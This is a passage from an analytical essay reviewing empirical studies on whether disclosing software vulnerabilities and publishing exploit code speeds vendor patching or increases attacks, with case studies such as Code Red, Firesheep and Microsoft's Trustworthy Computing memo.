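A simple comparison of average patching times would have been misleading. Some flaws had no patch when the study ended, and others were secret for a while and then became public. A hazard model can deal with both problems. The hazard is the chance that a vendor that has not yet patched a flaw will do so in the next moment, and the model estimates how much each circumstance multiplies that chance. In a common form, it is

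h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard at time t for a secret flaw, and x is 0 while the flaw is secret and 1 once it is public. Disclosure therefore multiplies the hazard by e^β. A flaw can move from x = 0 to x = 1 during the study, and a flaw that never gets a patch still counts for as long as the researchers observed it.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors about two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If a hypothetical vendor had a 2 per cent daily chance of releasing a patch while a flaw was secret, disclosure would raise that chance to 5 per cent and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20. The researchers estimated that instant disclosure would bring patches about 35 days earlier.

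Spafford had asked for this kind of evidence about speed, though the study measured when patches appeared and not how good they were. It also measured the effect of disclosure, not of releasing exploit code. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT disclosed, even though CERT refused to distribute exploits. This is some evidence that a notice can hurry a vendor without attack code, although CERT may have chosen to disclose the more important flaws, which vendors might have fixed faster anyway.

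The comparison has an unavoidable weakness because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. Disclosure will look more effective than it is if finders publish when they hear that a patch is nearly ready, and less effective if they publish because a vendor has stalled.

### A reanalysis that points the other way

Derek Jones got a less clear result from data that the researchers had released. In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016), he described the data as coming from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. This data includes 2,081 patches, so it cannot be the same 1,429 pairs.

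In the raw figures, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about. Jones suspected that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fixed those first. He therefore fitted a hazard model that controlled for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. He concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35 per cent longer on average, which would agree with the original study. But he called the model's quality "very poor". Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.15, and an improved version reached 0.23.

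Jones appears to have misread his own output. In a hazard model, a positive coefficient means a higher chance of a patch at any moment, and so a shorter wait. His average figure for private reports is positive, so vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner, as in the raw data. By his coefficients, a privately reported flaw of average severity was nearly three times as likely as a publicly disclosed one to be patched at any moment in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002 and 0.7 times as likely in 2003. Unless he labelled the two groups the wrong way round, public disclosure went with faster patching only in 2003.

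The reanalysis's model fits too poorly to overturn the 2010 result, and the original researchers reported consistent results from a second, public data set. Still, the reanalysis does not confirm their finding, and the figure of two and a half times is less certain than it looks.

### What vendors asked about a report

The Washington Post reported in *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015) that when members of L0pht told companies about bugs, officials often asked whether anybody else knew. The officials may have been working out how long they could safely wait to fix the bug, which is a reason to expect publication to have some effect.

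Christopher Budd joined the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handled reported flaws, in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), he recalled that Microsoft's product groups resisted fixes so often that his team kept a list of their excuses. One was "It's just a theoretical issue", almost the words L0pht had made into a slogan. Another was that nobody had found the flaw yet and nobody would. Budd sometimes felt closer to the outside researchers than to his own colleagues.

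A proof of concept removes the first excuse, and publication completely removes the second. Budd's account is therefore better evidence for publishing working code than anything in the 2010 study, though it comes from one company and he was recalling events from a decade earlier.

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors patched faster under pressure from legislation. This gives some support to Marcus Ranum, who had wanted the law to discipline careless vendors. The researchers also found that vendors were quicker to fix flaws that could expose or alter data than flaws that could make a system unavailable.

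### What an announcement costs

Schneier had argued that insecure software cost vendors almost nothing. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, used share prices to measure part of the cost. They ran an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected without it. Their sample covered about 146 announcements over more than five years, involving 18 publicly traded vendors.

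On average, a vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its market value, or $0.86 billion, on the day a flaw was announced. These figures imply an average company worth more than $130 billion, so the dollar amount is a poor guide to smaller vendors' losses. The sample also came from leading newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, and flaws that newspapers cover are probably more damaging to vendors than most flaws.

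The vendor lost a further 0.8 per cent if it had no patch ready when the flaw became public. Vendors therefore have a good reason to finish the patch before the announcement, as supporters of coordinated disclosure hope, but also a reason to try to delay the announcement. Telang and Wattal thought the second reason helped to explain why vendors were lobbying for legal limits on disclosure. Investors reacted no more harshly when an outsider found the flaw than when the vendor did.

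Competitors had noticed that security announcements could hurt a vendor. One security company published an alert about a rival's firewall on the day the rival usually held its annual investor conference. Such publicity puts pressure on the vendor, but its timing has nothing to do with users' needs.

A fall in the share price gives managers a reason to build safer software, but it does not show that they do so. Telang and Wattal said no earlier study had found that disclosure created even that incentive. They cited an estimate that a security fix costing $2,000 to $9,000 during testing could cost more than four to eight times as much after the product shipped. A vendor that expects outsiders to find and publish its flaws therefore has more to gain from finding them first.

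### Firesheep and SMBRelay

Evidence for the second claim comes mostly from individual cases, and two attack tools had very different results. Eric Butler, a programmer, released one of them, Firesheep, in October 2010. At the time, many websites encrypted their login pages but not the pages that followed. On those pages, the browser identified the user by sending a cookie, a short piece of text that anyone on the same open wireless network could copy. Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser, collected these cookies and listed the people they belonged to. Clicking a name opened that person's account.

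Security specialists had known about this weakness for years, and Firesheep let anyone in a café see it. Facebook began offering encryption for whole sessions in January 2011, and Twitter followed in March. Encrypted sessions later became normal across the web.

Judging by the timing, Firesheep probably led a few large sites to encrypt sooner, but it is hard to credit it with the rest of the switch. Google had already made full encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep's release. Most other sites switched years later, after encryption certificates had become free and browsers had started to warn users about unencrypted pages.

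Sir Dystic, who wrote Back Orifice, had much less success with his next well-known tool, SMBRelay, which he released on 21 March 2001 at a convention in Atlanta. It attacked SMB, the protocol that Windows machines used to share files. When a Windows machine tried to log in to the attacker's computer, SMBRelay passed the login messages to a target, which could be the victim's own machine. The attacker was then connected to the target with the victim's rights, without needing the password.

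Microsoft released a patch in November 2008, more than seven and a half years after SMBRelay came out. The patch stopped attackers from using SMBRelay to send a login back to the machine it came from, but they could still forward the login to a different machine.

Sir Dystic called the problem "a fundamental design flaw" and blamed Microsoft's wish to keep new products compatible with old ones. If he was right, the two cases differ mainly in how hard the problem was to fix. A website could encrypt its pages without asking its users to do anything, although it had to pay for extra computing. Microsoft could not change how Windows machines logged in to one another without risking trouble for customers with older machines. In the vendor cost model, publicity raises the cost of waiting, but this makes little difference if the cost of a fix is high enough. Back Orifice also exposed a design weakness,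 so the SMBRelay case gives reason to doubt that publishing Back Orifice could achieve what its makers hoped.

### What changed Microsoft

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent every full-time Microsoft employee a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. When employees had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". This was close to what Cult of the Dead Cow had demanded, and people have given the group some of the credit.

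Gates did not mention Back Orifice in the memo, which The Register reprinted in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He referred to the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and to "malicious and highly publicized computer viruses". He worried that customers would not use .NET, the company's new software platform, unless they trusted it. He also noted that new security problems were reported every week, and that a flaw in one product affected customers' view of the whole company. His silence about Back Orifice proves little, because an executive trying to rally the staff had no reason to praise hackers who had ridiculed them. But his concern about reputation suggests that a steady flow of published flaws had an effect.

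Microsoft's employees gave most of the credit to the worms of 2001. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalled that Code Red and Nimda made some customers reconsider using the company's web server. The worms also prompted its C++ compiler team to consider adding automatic defences to programs. In October Howard looked at some security bugs that the .NET team had found, and the team stopped development to train everyone and search for more. In December he spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates. Gates then read the book on secure programming that Howard had co-written, and the memo followed within weeks.

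Budd similarly said that the two worms had pushed his team "to the breaking point". Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) named Code Red, Nimda and the earlier e-mail worm "I Love You" as the attacks that led to the memo.

Customers had complained long before this. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) reports that Dan Kusnetzky of the research company IDC was surprised that Microsoft was "only now 'hearing'" demands its users had been making loudly for some time. The worms probably gave those complaints more weight, because a customer who had lost several days to Nimda could seriously threaten to buy from someone else. Since the worms put pressure on Microsoft through its customers, it makes little sense to ask which of the two changed the company.

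Joseph Menn, a journalist who wrote a book about Cult of the Dead Cow, gives the group a much larger role. On a podcast by the security company Forcepoint, he said that Back Orifice and its successor "forced Microsoft to get more serious about security". He told Bittner, in *Cult of the Dead Cow author Joseph Menn extended interview*, that ordinary criminals could already break into Windows machines, and that the group wanted to embarrass Microsoft into acting. In Fisher's *Q&A* he accepted that more people would "definitely" be hacked as a result.

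Menn also described a division of labour between Cult of the Dead Cow and L0pht, which had four members in common over the years. L0pht published advisories and mostly followed the rules. A vendor that ignored L0pht could expect rougher treatment from Cult of the Dead Cow. On this account, Back Orifice worked partly by making L0pht's private reports harder to ignore, which would explain why the tool's influence is difficult to isolate.

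Goerzen and Coleman are more cautious. They describe a campaign by many hackers that damaged Microsoft's reputation over several years and eventually coaxed it into changing. Back Orifice was perhaps the campaign's most infamous episode, but it began earlier. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released pwdump, a tool that let someone with administrator access extract scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. That summer, some Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's most vocal hacker critics, and its NT marketing director said, "The hackers do a service." One guest, Yobie Benjamin, called the dinner a good first effort, but Mudge of L0pht nearly walked out and thought the employees had been forced to come.

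Microsoft had started talking to its critics a year before Back Orifice, but it had not yet changed much, and Back Orifice does not seem to have prompted quick changes. When the second version was about to appear in July 1999, Microsoft said it was warning customers and working with antivirus and intrusion-detection companies. These measures targeted the tool rather than the design of Windows. Almost two years later, when Budd arrived, the security response team still belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server, because nobody else at Microsoft had seen the value of fixing reported flaws.

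The memo came almost three and a half years after Back Orifice but only four months after Nimda. It was the third security initiative in a year, according to *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002). This timing strongly suggests that the worms were the immediate cause. Embarrassment may still have made Microsoft more willing to act. The Register complained that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" for Microsoft to make even a simple change to Outlook, its e-mail program.

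Menn read the group's internal e-mails, and Goerzen and Coleman drew on dozens of interviews as well as archives. These sources are good evidence of what the hackers intended, whom they met and the order of events, but weaker evidence of why Microsoft's executives made a decision. They cannot establish what the company would have done without Back Orifice. Former hackers have an interest in remembering their campaign as a success, while Microsoft's employees have an interest in crediting criminal attacks, because that is less embarrassing than having learned from critics the company had dismissed. Still, Howard and Budd worked at Microsoft in 2001, so their evidence about its priorities deserves more weight.

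These accounts can be reconciled if published exploit instructions helped the people who wrote Code Red and Nimda. Scott Culp said that researchers had published such instructions for every flaw that the worms used. Publication would then have helped to change Microsoft, but largely through the damage that the worms did to its customers. Ranum's objection would apply with full force, because the pressure on Microsoft would have come from harm to third parties.

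Hackers also influenced Microsoft more directly, by going to work for it. Menn credits Window Snyder, who came from the security company @stake, as the driving force behind Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large 2004 update that turned on a firewall by default. Microsoft hired Snyder because she knew how to secure software, and it could have hired such people without anyone releasing a tool for taking over home computers.

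Whatever prompted Gates's memo, it took years to produce safer software. Barely a month after he sent it, somebody found a security flaw in a new .NET programming tool. The Slammer and Blaster worms of 2003 did even more damage than the worms of 2001. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has studied Windows since about the time of the memo, wrote in Microsoft's 2022 collection that exploitable bugs had definitely become harder to find but that there were more places to look.

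In 1998 Cult of the Dead Cow asked for a version of Windows in which even a malicious program could do no damage. Microsoft believed in those years that no system could offer this. Lee Holmes, a security architect at the company, recalled the enthusiasm in 2001 for its "10 Immutable Laws of Security", several of which amounted to the rule that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker can run a program on it. By 2022 Holmes was glad that the industry had moved away from such absolutes and had found ways to limit and detect attackers who had already broken into a system. He attributed this to changes in the industry and did not mention Back Orifice.

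## Does published exploit code lead to more attacks?

If the worms of 2001 did more than Back Orifice to change Microsoft, it matters whether published exploit instructions helped people write those worms. Culp was sure they had. He wrote that the worms used techniques researchers had published and, in some cases, the same file names and exploit code.

A worm that contains someone else's file names is good evidence that its author had the published code and saved time by using it. It is weaker evidence that the worm would not have existed without that code, because a capable author may copy code just to avoid work. Culp also did not say which of the five worms contained copied code. Others had already examined Code Red, the best known of the five, and reached a different conclusion.

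### Code Red and the worm before it

Code Red exploited a buffer overrun in IIS, Microsoft's web server. eEye Digital Security told Microsoft about the flaw in May 2001 and waited for the patch before publishing a detailed advisory on 18 June, according to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned* (2001). The worm appeared in mid-July. By its peak on 19 July, it had infected 359,000 servers, according to *Code Red worm July 13 2001*. CAIDA, a group that studies internet traffic, reported that the worm probed machines so often that day that it infected many of them while administrators were installing the patch.

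Levy compared Code Red with eEye's advisory and found that the worm exploited the flaw in a different and more sophisticated way. Levy also wrote that Code Red was based on an earlier worm, which attacked another IIS flaw whose details nobody had published. In *RE: more Code Red analysis*, a mailing-list message of 7 August 2001, eEye's Marc Maiffret said the two worms worked almost identically. The older one was set to attack the White House website on the 9th instead of the 19th.

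Microsoft had fixed the older worm's flaw without describing it, so security companies had no signature (a pattern that monitoring software uses to recognise an attack) for it. Maiffret thought this was one reason hardly anyone had heard of the worm.

If Levy and Maiffret are right, at least one worm author didn't need published details, and silence about a flaw can leave defenders unable to see attacks on it. The details may still have helped whoever wrote Code Red, since an attacker can learn from an advisory where a mistake is and then find a better way to exploit it. Tim Toole, one of two administrators who found the earlier worm at Sandia National Laboratories, told PCWorld that its author seemed to have waited for news of another hole and then adapted a worm that already worked. Levy agreed that the announcement had triggered Code Red, but thought Microsoft's advisory was as likely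 a trigger as eEye's. If so, the limited notice that Culp recommended could also have triggered it.

Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation made a separate complaint. He thought eEye's published analysis of how Code Red worked had helped someone release a more aggressive version four days later. The second version did share almost all its code with the first, according to CAIDA. But anyone with an infected server already had a copy of the worm to study, and the original author would not have needed the analysis.

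Smith also pointed out that eEye sold a product to protect IIS, so the company stood to gain from problems with IIS. Culp's employer had an interest in blaming researchers for attacks on its software. Neither side could check what the worm's author had read. To find out whether publication usually leads to more attacks, researchers have to count attacks on many flaws.

### Fourteen decoy computers

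In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on honeypots. A honeypot is a decoy computer that nobody uses for real work, so any traffic to it is suspicious. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched recordings of all the traffic to 14 honeypots for signatures of attacks on each flaw. The honeypots ran Windows, Linux and other systems, and the recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

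The researchers classed each flaw as secret, public without a patch, or patched, and examined how the number of attacks changed when a flaw moved from one group to another. In their simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and patching a public flaw removed 0.48.

Both figures contain an arithmetic error. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on public, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the researchers entered this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds about 0.25 attacks a day and patching makes almost no difference.

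The researchers preferred a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws. It showed that publishing a secret flaw added 0.11 attacks per machine per day, and releasing a patch for a public flaw added another 0.17. In a third model, which also allowed for the time since publication and since the patch, attacks on a public flaw fell sharply when the patch came out and then slowly rose again. The size of that effect is hard to believe, because the model predicted tens of attacks a day on machines that had recorded fewer than one per flaw on average. By all three methods, publishing a flaw without a patch brings more attacks, but the estimated effect of a patch differs between them.

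The results were clearer for flaws that were not publicly known before the patch. In the third model, attacks spiked when the patch came out and then declined. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a patch and 40 days after when there was not. Arora and colleagues concluded that attackers learn from patches, because a patch shows what the vendor changed.

Withholding exploit code does nothing about this, especially for open-source software, whose fixes are public. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on GitHub. For 97.1 per cent of them, programmers had made the fix before the flaw was officially announced, by a median of 18 days.

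Arora and colleagues also tested whether attacks depended on the existence of public exploit code or instructions, and found no statistically significant effect. This result bears most directly on the dispute, but it is very weak evidence. Attackers had tried only 44 of the 328 flaws, and after accounting for the differences between those 44, the researchers had almost nothing left from which to estimate the effect of code. As they acknowledged, honeypots record attempted attacks rather than damage, and probably attract more crude attacks than skilled ones.

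### Attacks that start and end sooner

A much larger study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. All the firms were clients of one security company.

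Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more firms, but the total number of attacks stayed the same. The effect was greater when people were reporting many flaws, possibly because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders.

The two researchers gave more detail in an earlier version, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, a chapter in a 2013 book that Bruce Schneier edited. They described the spread of attacks with an S-shaped curve:

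N(t) = P / (1 + e^(−(Rt − D)))

N(t) is the number of firms that attackers have targeted by time t, and P is the number they eventually target. R sets how steeply the curve climbs, and a larger D delays it. Full disclosure moved the curve forward by about 12 days and raised P only slightly.

They also used a hazard model, like the one for vendors' patches, to estimate the risk that a firm would see its first attack on a given day. They reported that full disclosure raised this risk by 49.7 per cent, but 0.497 is the model's coefficient β, so the correct increase is e^0.497 − 1, or about 64 per cent. The total number of alerts was about 3.6 per cent lower in this version, a difference that had disappeared by 2015.

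In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explained the pattern as a race between attackers and defenders. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, which they took as a sign that defenders had reacted faster and attackers had moved on. They therefore did not conclude that limited disclosure was better. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred the faster defence from the attackers' behaviour.

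Every firm in the study paid a security company to watch its network. The researchers thought it possible, "and perhaps even likely", that attackers would turn to people without such protection. The study has no data on those people, who are the average users Marcus Ranum worried about.

The study also can't isolate the effect of exploit code, because it counted a Bugtraq post as full disclosure whether the post contained a working exploit or only a description. The earlier version also counted flaws that the vendor had heard about first, as long as they appeared on a public forum. The researchers expected this to make the effect harder to detect, so the true effect of publishing without notifying the vendor may be larger.

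### When the exploit comes before the patch

Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned two studies that looked at exploit code. *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, covered 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 47 days earlier than when it came out afterwards. Cyentia suggested three possible explanations and promised to test them.

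It did so a year later. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* covered 59,695 flaws published between 2017 and 2020 and used repair records from nearly 500 organisations. The shift was now 98 days, with a median of 90. The gap kept growing the longer Cyentia followed the flaws, so the larger figure does not mean that the effect had doubled.

| Hypothesis | Main evidence | Cyentia's verdict |
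|---|---|---|
| Early exploit code makes users fix flaws sooner | Remediation took 63 days on average when the code came first, and 53 when the patch came first | Rejected |
| Early exploit code helps defenders detect attacks sooner | Detection signatures tended to appear later when the code came first | Rejected |
| Early exploit code helps attackers attack sooner | Attacks came 98 days earlier; exploited flaws with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, at six times as many organisations | Not rejected |

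Cyentia concluded from observational data that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders. It said it had ruled out every other explanation for the shift, but several remain.

Slow vendors may account for some of the 98 days, which Cyentia measured from the release of the patch. If a vendor takes an extra month to release a patch, an attack on the same date falls a month earlier relative to the patch. Finders often publish exploit code before the patch because the vendor is slow. Users are worse off either way, but the exploit code would not be the whole cause.

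The same problem affects the remediation figures, which Cyentia measured from the day a flaw entered the CVE list. Users may have spent the extra ten days waiting for a patch to be released. The figures are still evidence against the idea that an early exploit gets machines fixed sooner, but they don't show that early exploits made users slower to install patches.

Cyentia wrote that the argument that early exploit code speeds up the release of patches "holds little water", but it had measured when users fixed their machines, not how vendors responded. The 2010 study of vendors' patching times found that disclosure made vendors release patches faster.

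Better detection is harder to rule out as an explanation than Cyentia suggested. A monitoring system can't detect an attack until it has a signature for it, and for 17 per cent of the exploited flaws, an attack was detected on the first day the signature was in use. Those attacks had probably started earlier. Cyentia replied that less than 0.2 per cent of all attack activity fell on that first day. But if attacks had continued at a constant rate for two years, each day would account for about 0.14 per cent of them, so the low figure does not show that they began after the signature was introduced.

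Published code may also help people write signatures. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) looked at 37 flaws with published rules for spotting attacks in computer logs. For 33 of them, a proof of concept was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days. We would expect this order if rule writers learn from exploits, though the gap also gave attackers about three weeks' head start. Cyentia's result on signatures doesn't contradict this, because it compared code released before the patch with code released after it, not published code with no published code.

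The 15-fold figure is the least reliable of Cyentia's results. Researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, and attackers tend to target the same kinds of flaws, so a flaw could have both public exploit code and many attacks without one causing the other. When Cyentia looked only at flaws that let attackers run code remotely, the ratio rose to nearly 30. A mixture of serious and trivial flaws therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but popularity still could. Some of the alarms also came from companies' own mock attacks, as Cyentia had conceded in 2020, and the people who run these use public exploits too.

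Kenna commissioned the study, which is a further reason for caution. Its customers were paying to learn which flaws were dangerous, so it had a commercial interest in the finding that exploit code is a sign of danger. Cyentia did describe its data and tests in enough detail for readers to find these problems.

Even so, the link between public code and attacks is strong. According to Cyentia's figures, attackers exploited about 20 per cent of the flaws that had public code and about 2.6 per cent of the others. Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. But about two thirds of the exploited flaws in the same data had no known public code, so withholding code would not have prevented most of them from being exploited.

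### How quickly users patch

The harm from an exploit published after the patch depends on how many users have installed the patch by then. In Cyentia's 2020 data, organisations took about a month to fix half the vulnerable machines and about five months to fix 80 per cent. Attackers took around two and a half months to reach half the organisations they would eventually target.

On these figures, almost every machine is still vulnerable to an exploit released on the same day as the patch, and about half are vulnerable to one released 30 days later. Cyentia wanted people who find vulnerabilities to leave more time between the patch and the exploit, and praised Google's 2021 "90+30" policy for doing so.

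Repair times varied between products by much more than the gap between 63 and 53 days. Organisations fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took about 900 days for Linux and the business software SAP. Cyentia credited automatic updates for much of Google's and Microsoft's advantage. These figures support Ranum's preference for automatic updates over publishing exploits.

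Users do not seem to install updates much faster after alarming news. In *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024), Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo found that firms updated the software behind their websites no sooner when the update fixed a publicly disclosed severe flaw. Cloud hosting shortened the delay, and technical complexity lengthened it. Culp likewise observed that few people had installed the patches against the worms of 2001. According to a study that Florêncio and Herley cite in the 2013 book, fewer than 40 per cent of system administrators had installed a patch against another worm, Slapper, long after the patch came out.

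Florêncio and Herley add that Slapper never did the damage people feared. They argue that a criminal who attacks people in large numbers needs the average attack to be profitable, so many possible attacks never happen. Cyentia's 2020 data fit this argument too. For each of three quarters of the 473 exploited flaws, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected any attack. Only about 6 per cent of the flaws had attacks detected by at least one organisation in a hundred. Often nobody carries out an attack even when an exploit is public and a machine is unpatched.

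### Attack dates that were really publication dates

Newer databases cover far more flaws, but their dates are easy to misread. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to measure how long attackers had exploited each flaw before there was a fix. In their first attempt, 2,225 of the 5,620 exploitation dates (40 per cent) were actually the dates when exploit code was published. A program that collected entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, had recorded each entry as an attack.

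When the researchers corrected the mistake, the number of flaws that attackers had apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. In the uncorrected data, attacks often appeared to begin on the day exploit code was published, but only because both dates came from the same record. Cyentia drew much of its data from security devices on real networks, so this mistake probably had little effect on its results.

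Even the corrected data are weak evidence of when attacks began. Of the 3,756 dates, 2,401 were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the first attack. Only 875 came from direct observation, nearly all by honeypots. About 36 per cent of the exploited flaws had public exploit code, close to Cyentia's figure of a third.

Estimates of how soon exploit code appears also vary widely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days after disclosure, using only Exploit-DB and posts on messaging channels. They cite a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues that found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* reported a median of 12 days for serious flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. These studies covered different flaws and searched different places, so the figures can't show whether exploits now appear faster than they used to.

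### Why the studies disagree about the number of attacks

The findings are most consistent on timing. Attacks come earlier when finders publish details without waiting, and earlier relative to the patch when exploit code comes out first. They conflict on the total number of attacks, with Mitra and Ransbotham finding no change and Cyentia finding 15 times as much activity where exploit code was public.

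Much of this disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, nearly every flaw eventually became public. Reporting a flaw to CERT delayed the announcement, usually until there was a patch or 45 to 180 days had passed. Their result therefore means only that an early announcement leads to about as many attacks as a late one, and doesn't show whether publication itself affects the number of attacks.

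Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012), whose work Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, used records from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were publicly disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. Comparing each flaw before and after disclosure avoids the problem that attackers and researchers prefer the same flaws. But there were few attacks to begin with, and the comparison shows the effect of disclosure as a whole rather than of exploit code alone.

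Disclosure doesn't always lead to more attacks. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that attackers did not exploit more flaws when large technology firms more than doubled the number they disclosed. The firms had found many of these flaws themselves and could prepare fixes before disclosure.

The studies also seem to disagree about defenders. Mitra and Ransbotham inferred that full disclosure made defenders react faster, while Cyentia found that repairs and signatures came more slowly when exploit code was published before the patch. Both could be right about the people they studied, because a security company can block an attack on its clients' networks within days without touching the flawed software, whereas Cyentia counted only machines that their owners had fixed. The results on signatures are harder to reconcile, because a security company would use signatures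 to block the attack.

Arora and colleagues' finding that patches attract attackers is consistent with Cyentia's advice to release the patch first, because a patch informs attackers but also gives users a way to protect themselves. When exploit code is released before the patch, most users have nothing to install. Once there is a patch, the case for publishing code depends on how much the code adds to what attackers can already work out from the patch, and none of these studies measured that. It probably adds less for a skilled attacker than for a script kiddie, and less now that AI models can write exploits from patches.

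## Would attackers have had the flaw or tool anyway?

Publication adds harm only to the extent that it gives attackers something they lacked. The worm that came before Code Red attacked a flaw whose details nobody had published, so its author did not need disclosure to write it. Rauch thought attackers often knew about a flaw before it was published, and Ranum thought few of them did, which explains much of their disagreement.

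Both sides could be right about the same flaw. A few skilled intruders may have known about it for months before someone posted it and thousands of script kiddies found out. Knowing about a flaw is also different from having a program that exploits it. Back Orifice used documented functions, and NetBus was already available, so the release taught competent programmers very little, but it gave a free, working program to people who could not write one themselves.

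### Rescorla's test

Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, expressed the question as a formula. In June 2004 Rescorla explained on a mailing list that a flaw an honest researcher finds and keeps quiet about causes no break-ins unless attackers find it too. The researcher therefore has to compare the harm from telling everyone now with the harm attackers might cause if they found the flaw later.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), he divided the harm into two parts. C_priv is the cost of attacks while only a small group of attackers knows about the flaw, and C_pub is the cost of attacks after everyone knows. If the researcher discloses the flaw, users suffer C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, they suffer both costs, but only if attackers rediscover the flaw, which has probability p. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if

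p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p must be more than 50 per cent if private and public attacks do equal damage, and more than 91 per cent if private attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones.

Rescorla made several assumptions that favoured disclosure. For example, he treated everyone who might rediscover the flaw as an attacker, and assumed that a fix would come out on the day of the announcement.

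Evidence is mixed on whether attacks do more harm before or after a flaw is disclosed. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks increased after disclosure, which suggests that the harm afterward (C_pub) is much larger, but they counted attacks, not damage. Rescorla expected attackers with a secret exploit to choose more valuable targets, although he noted that even valuable machines often go unpatched for days or weeks after an announcement.

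The test compares disclosure with complete silence, so it does not show whether the finder should tell only the vendor. Rescorla conceded in a footnote that the search might be worthwhile if vendors could fix flaws without revealing them, perhaps in a routine update. He thought this was generally impossible for open-source software. His argument is therefore mainly against searching for flaws at all, though he made an exception for research into new kinds of flaw.

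### Is the supply of flaws running out?

Rescorla thought the chance of two people finding the same flaw might be close to zero. This would be true if a program contained an almost endless supply of flaws and people found them in random order. Fixing one flaw would then do little good, because attackers would still have plenty of others.

If a program has a limited supply of flaws, people should find fewer of them as it ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in a public database of flaws and found no reliable sign of it in any of the four systems he examined, which included Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the rate of discovery could be constant, though the data did not prove it. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching. If more people searched each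 year, they could find a steady number of flaws even as the supply shrank.

Rescorla then pooled 1,391 flaws, knowing that this would exaggerate any decline. In this best case for disclosure, he put the time needed to find half the flaws at 2.5 years in one part of the paper and about 3.5 years in another. His fitted curve implies 2.8 years, and a 22 per cent chance that someone will find a given flaw within a year.

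Rescorla doubted that disclosure was worthwhile even if attackers would eventually find every flaw. Economists usually discount future harm by 3 to 12 per cent for each year of delay. At those rates, disclosure reduces total harm only if a flaw that attackers find first does at least 12 to 52 per cent more damage than one that a researcher discloses. He thought even 10 per cent more damage was unlikely, because administrators would notice widespread attacks and some observers thought attackers' secrets leaked after about a month.

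Other researchers disputed that p, the rate of independent rediscovery, was close to zero, including Christopher Cramer on Bugtraq in January 2004. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in a lot of experience, the bugs one person found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the rate was "certainly an open question". He had already accepted in his paper that a rate of zero was unrealistic, and suggested that people might repeatedly find a few obvious flaws while leaving many obscure ones undiscovered.

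In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with better data on a single system. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and examined old source code by hand to establish when each flaw had appeared. They reasoned that if discovery had not slowed even there, it had presumably not slowed in less careful projects either.

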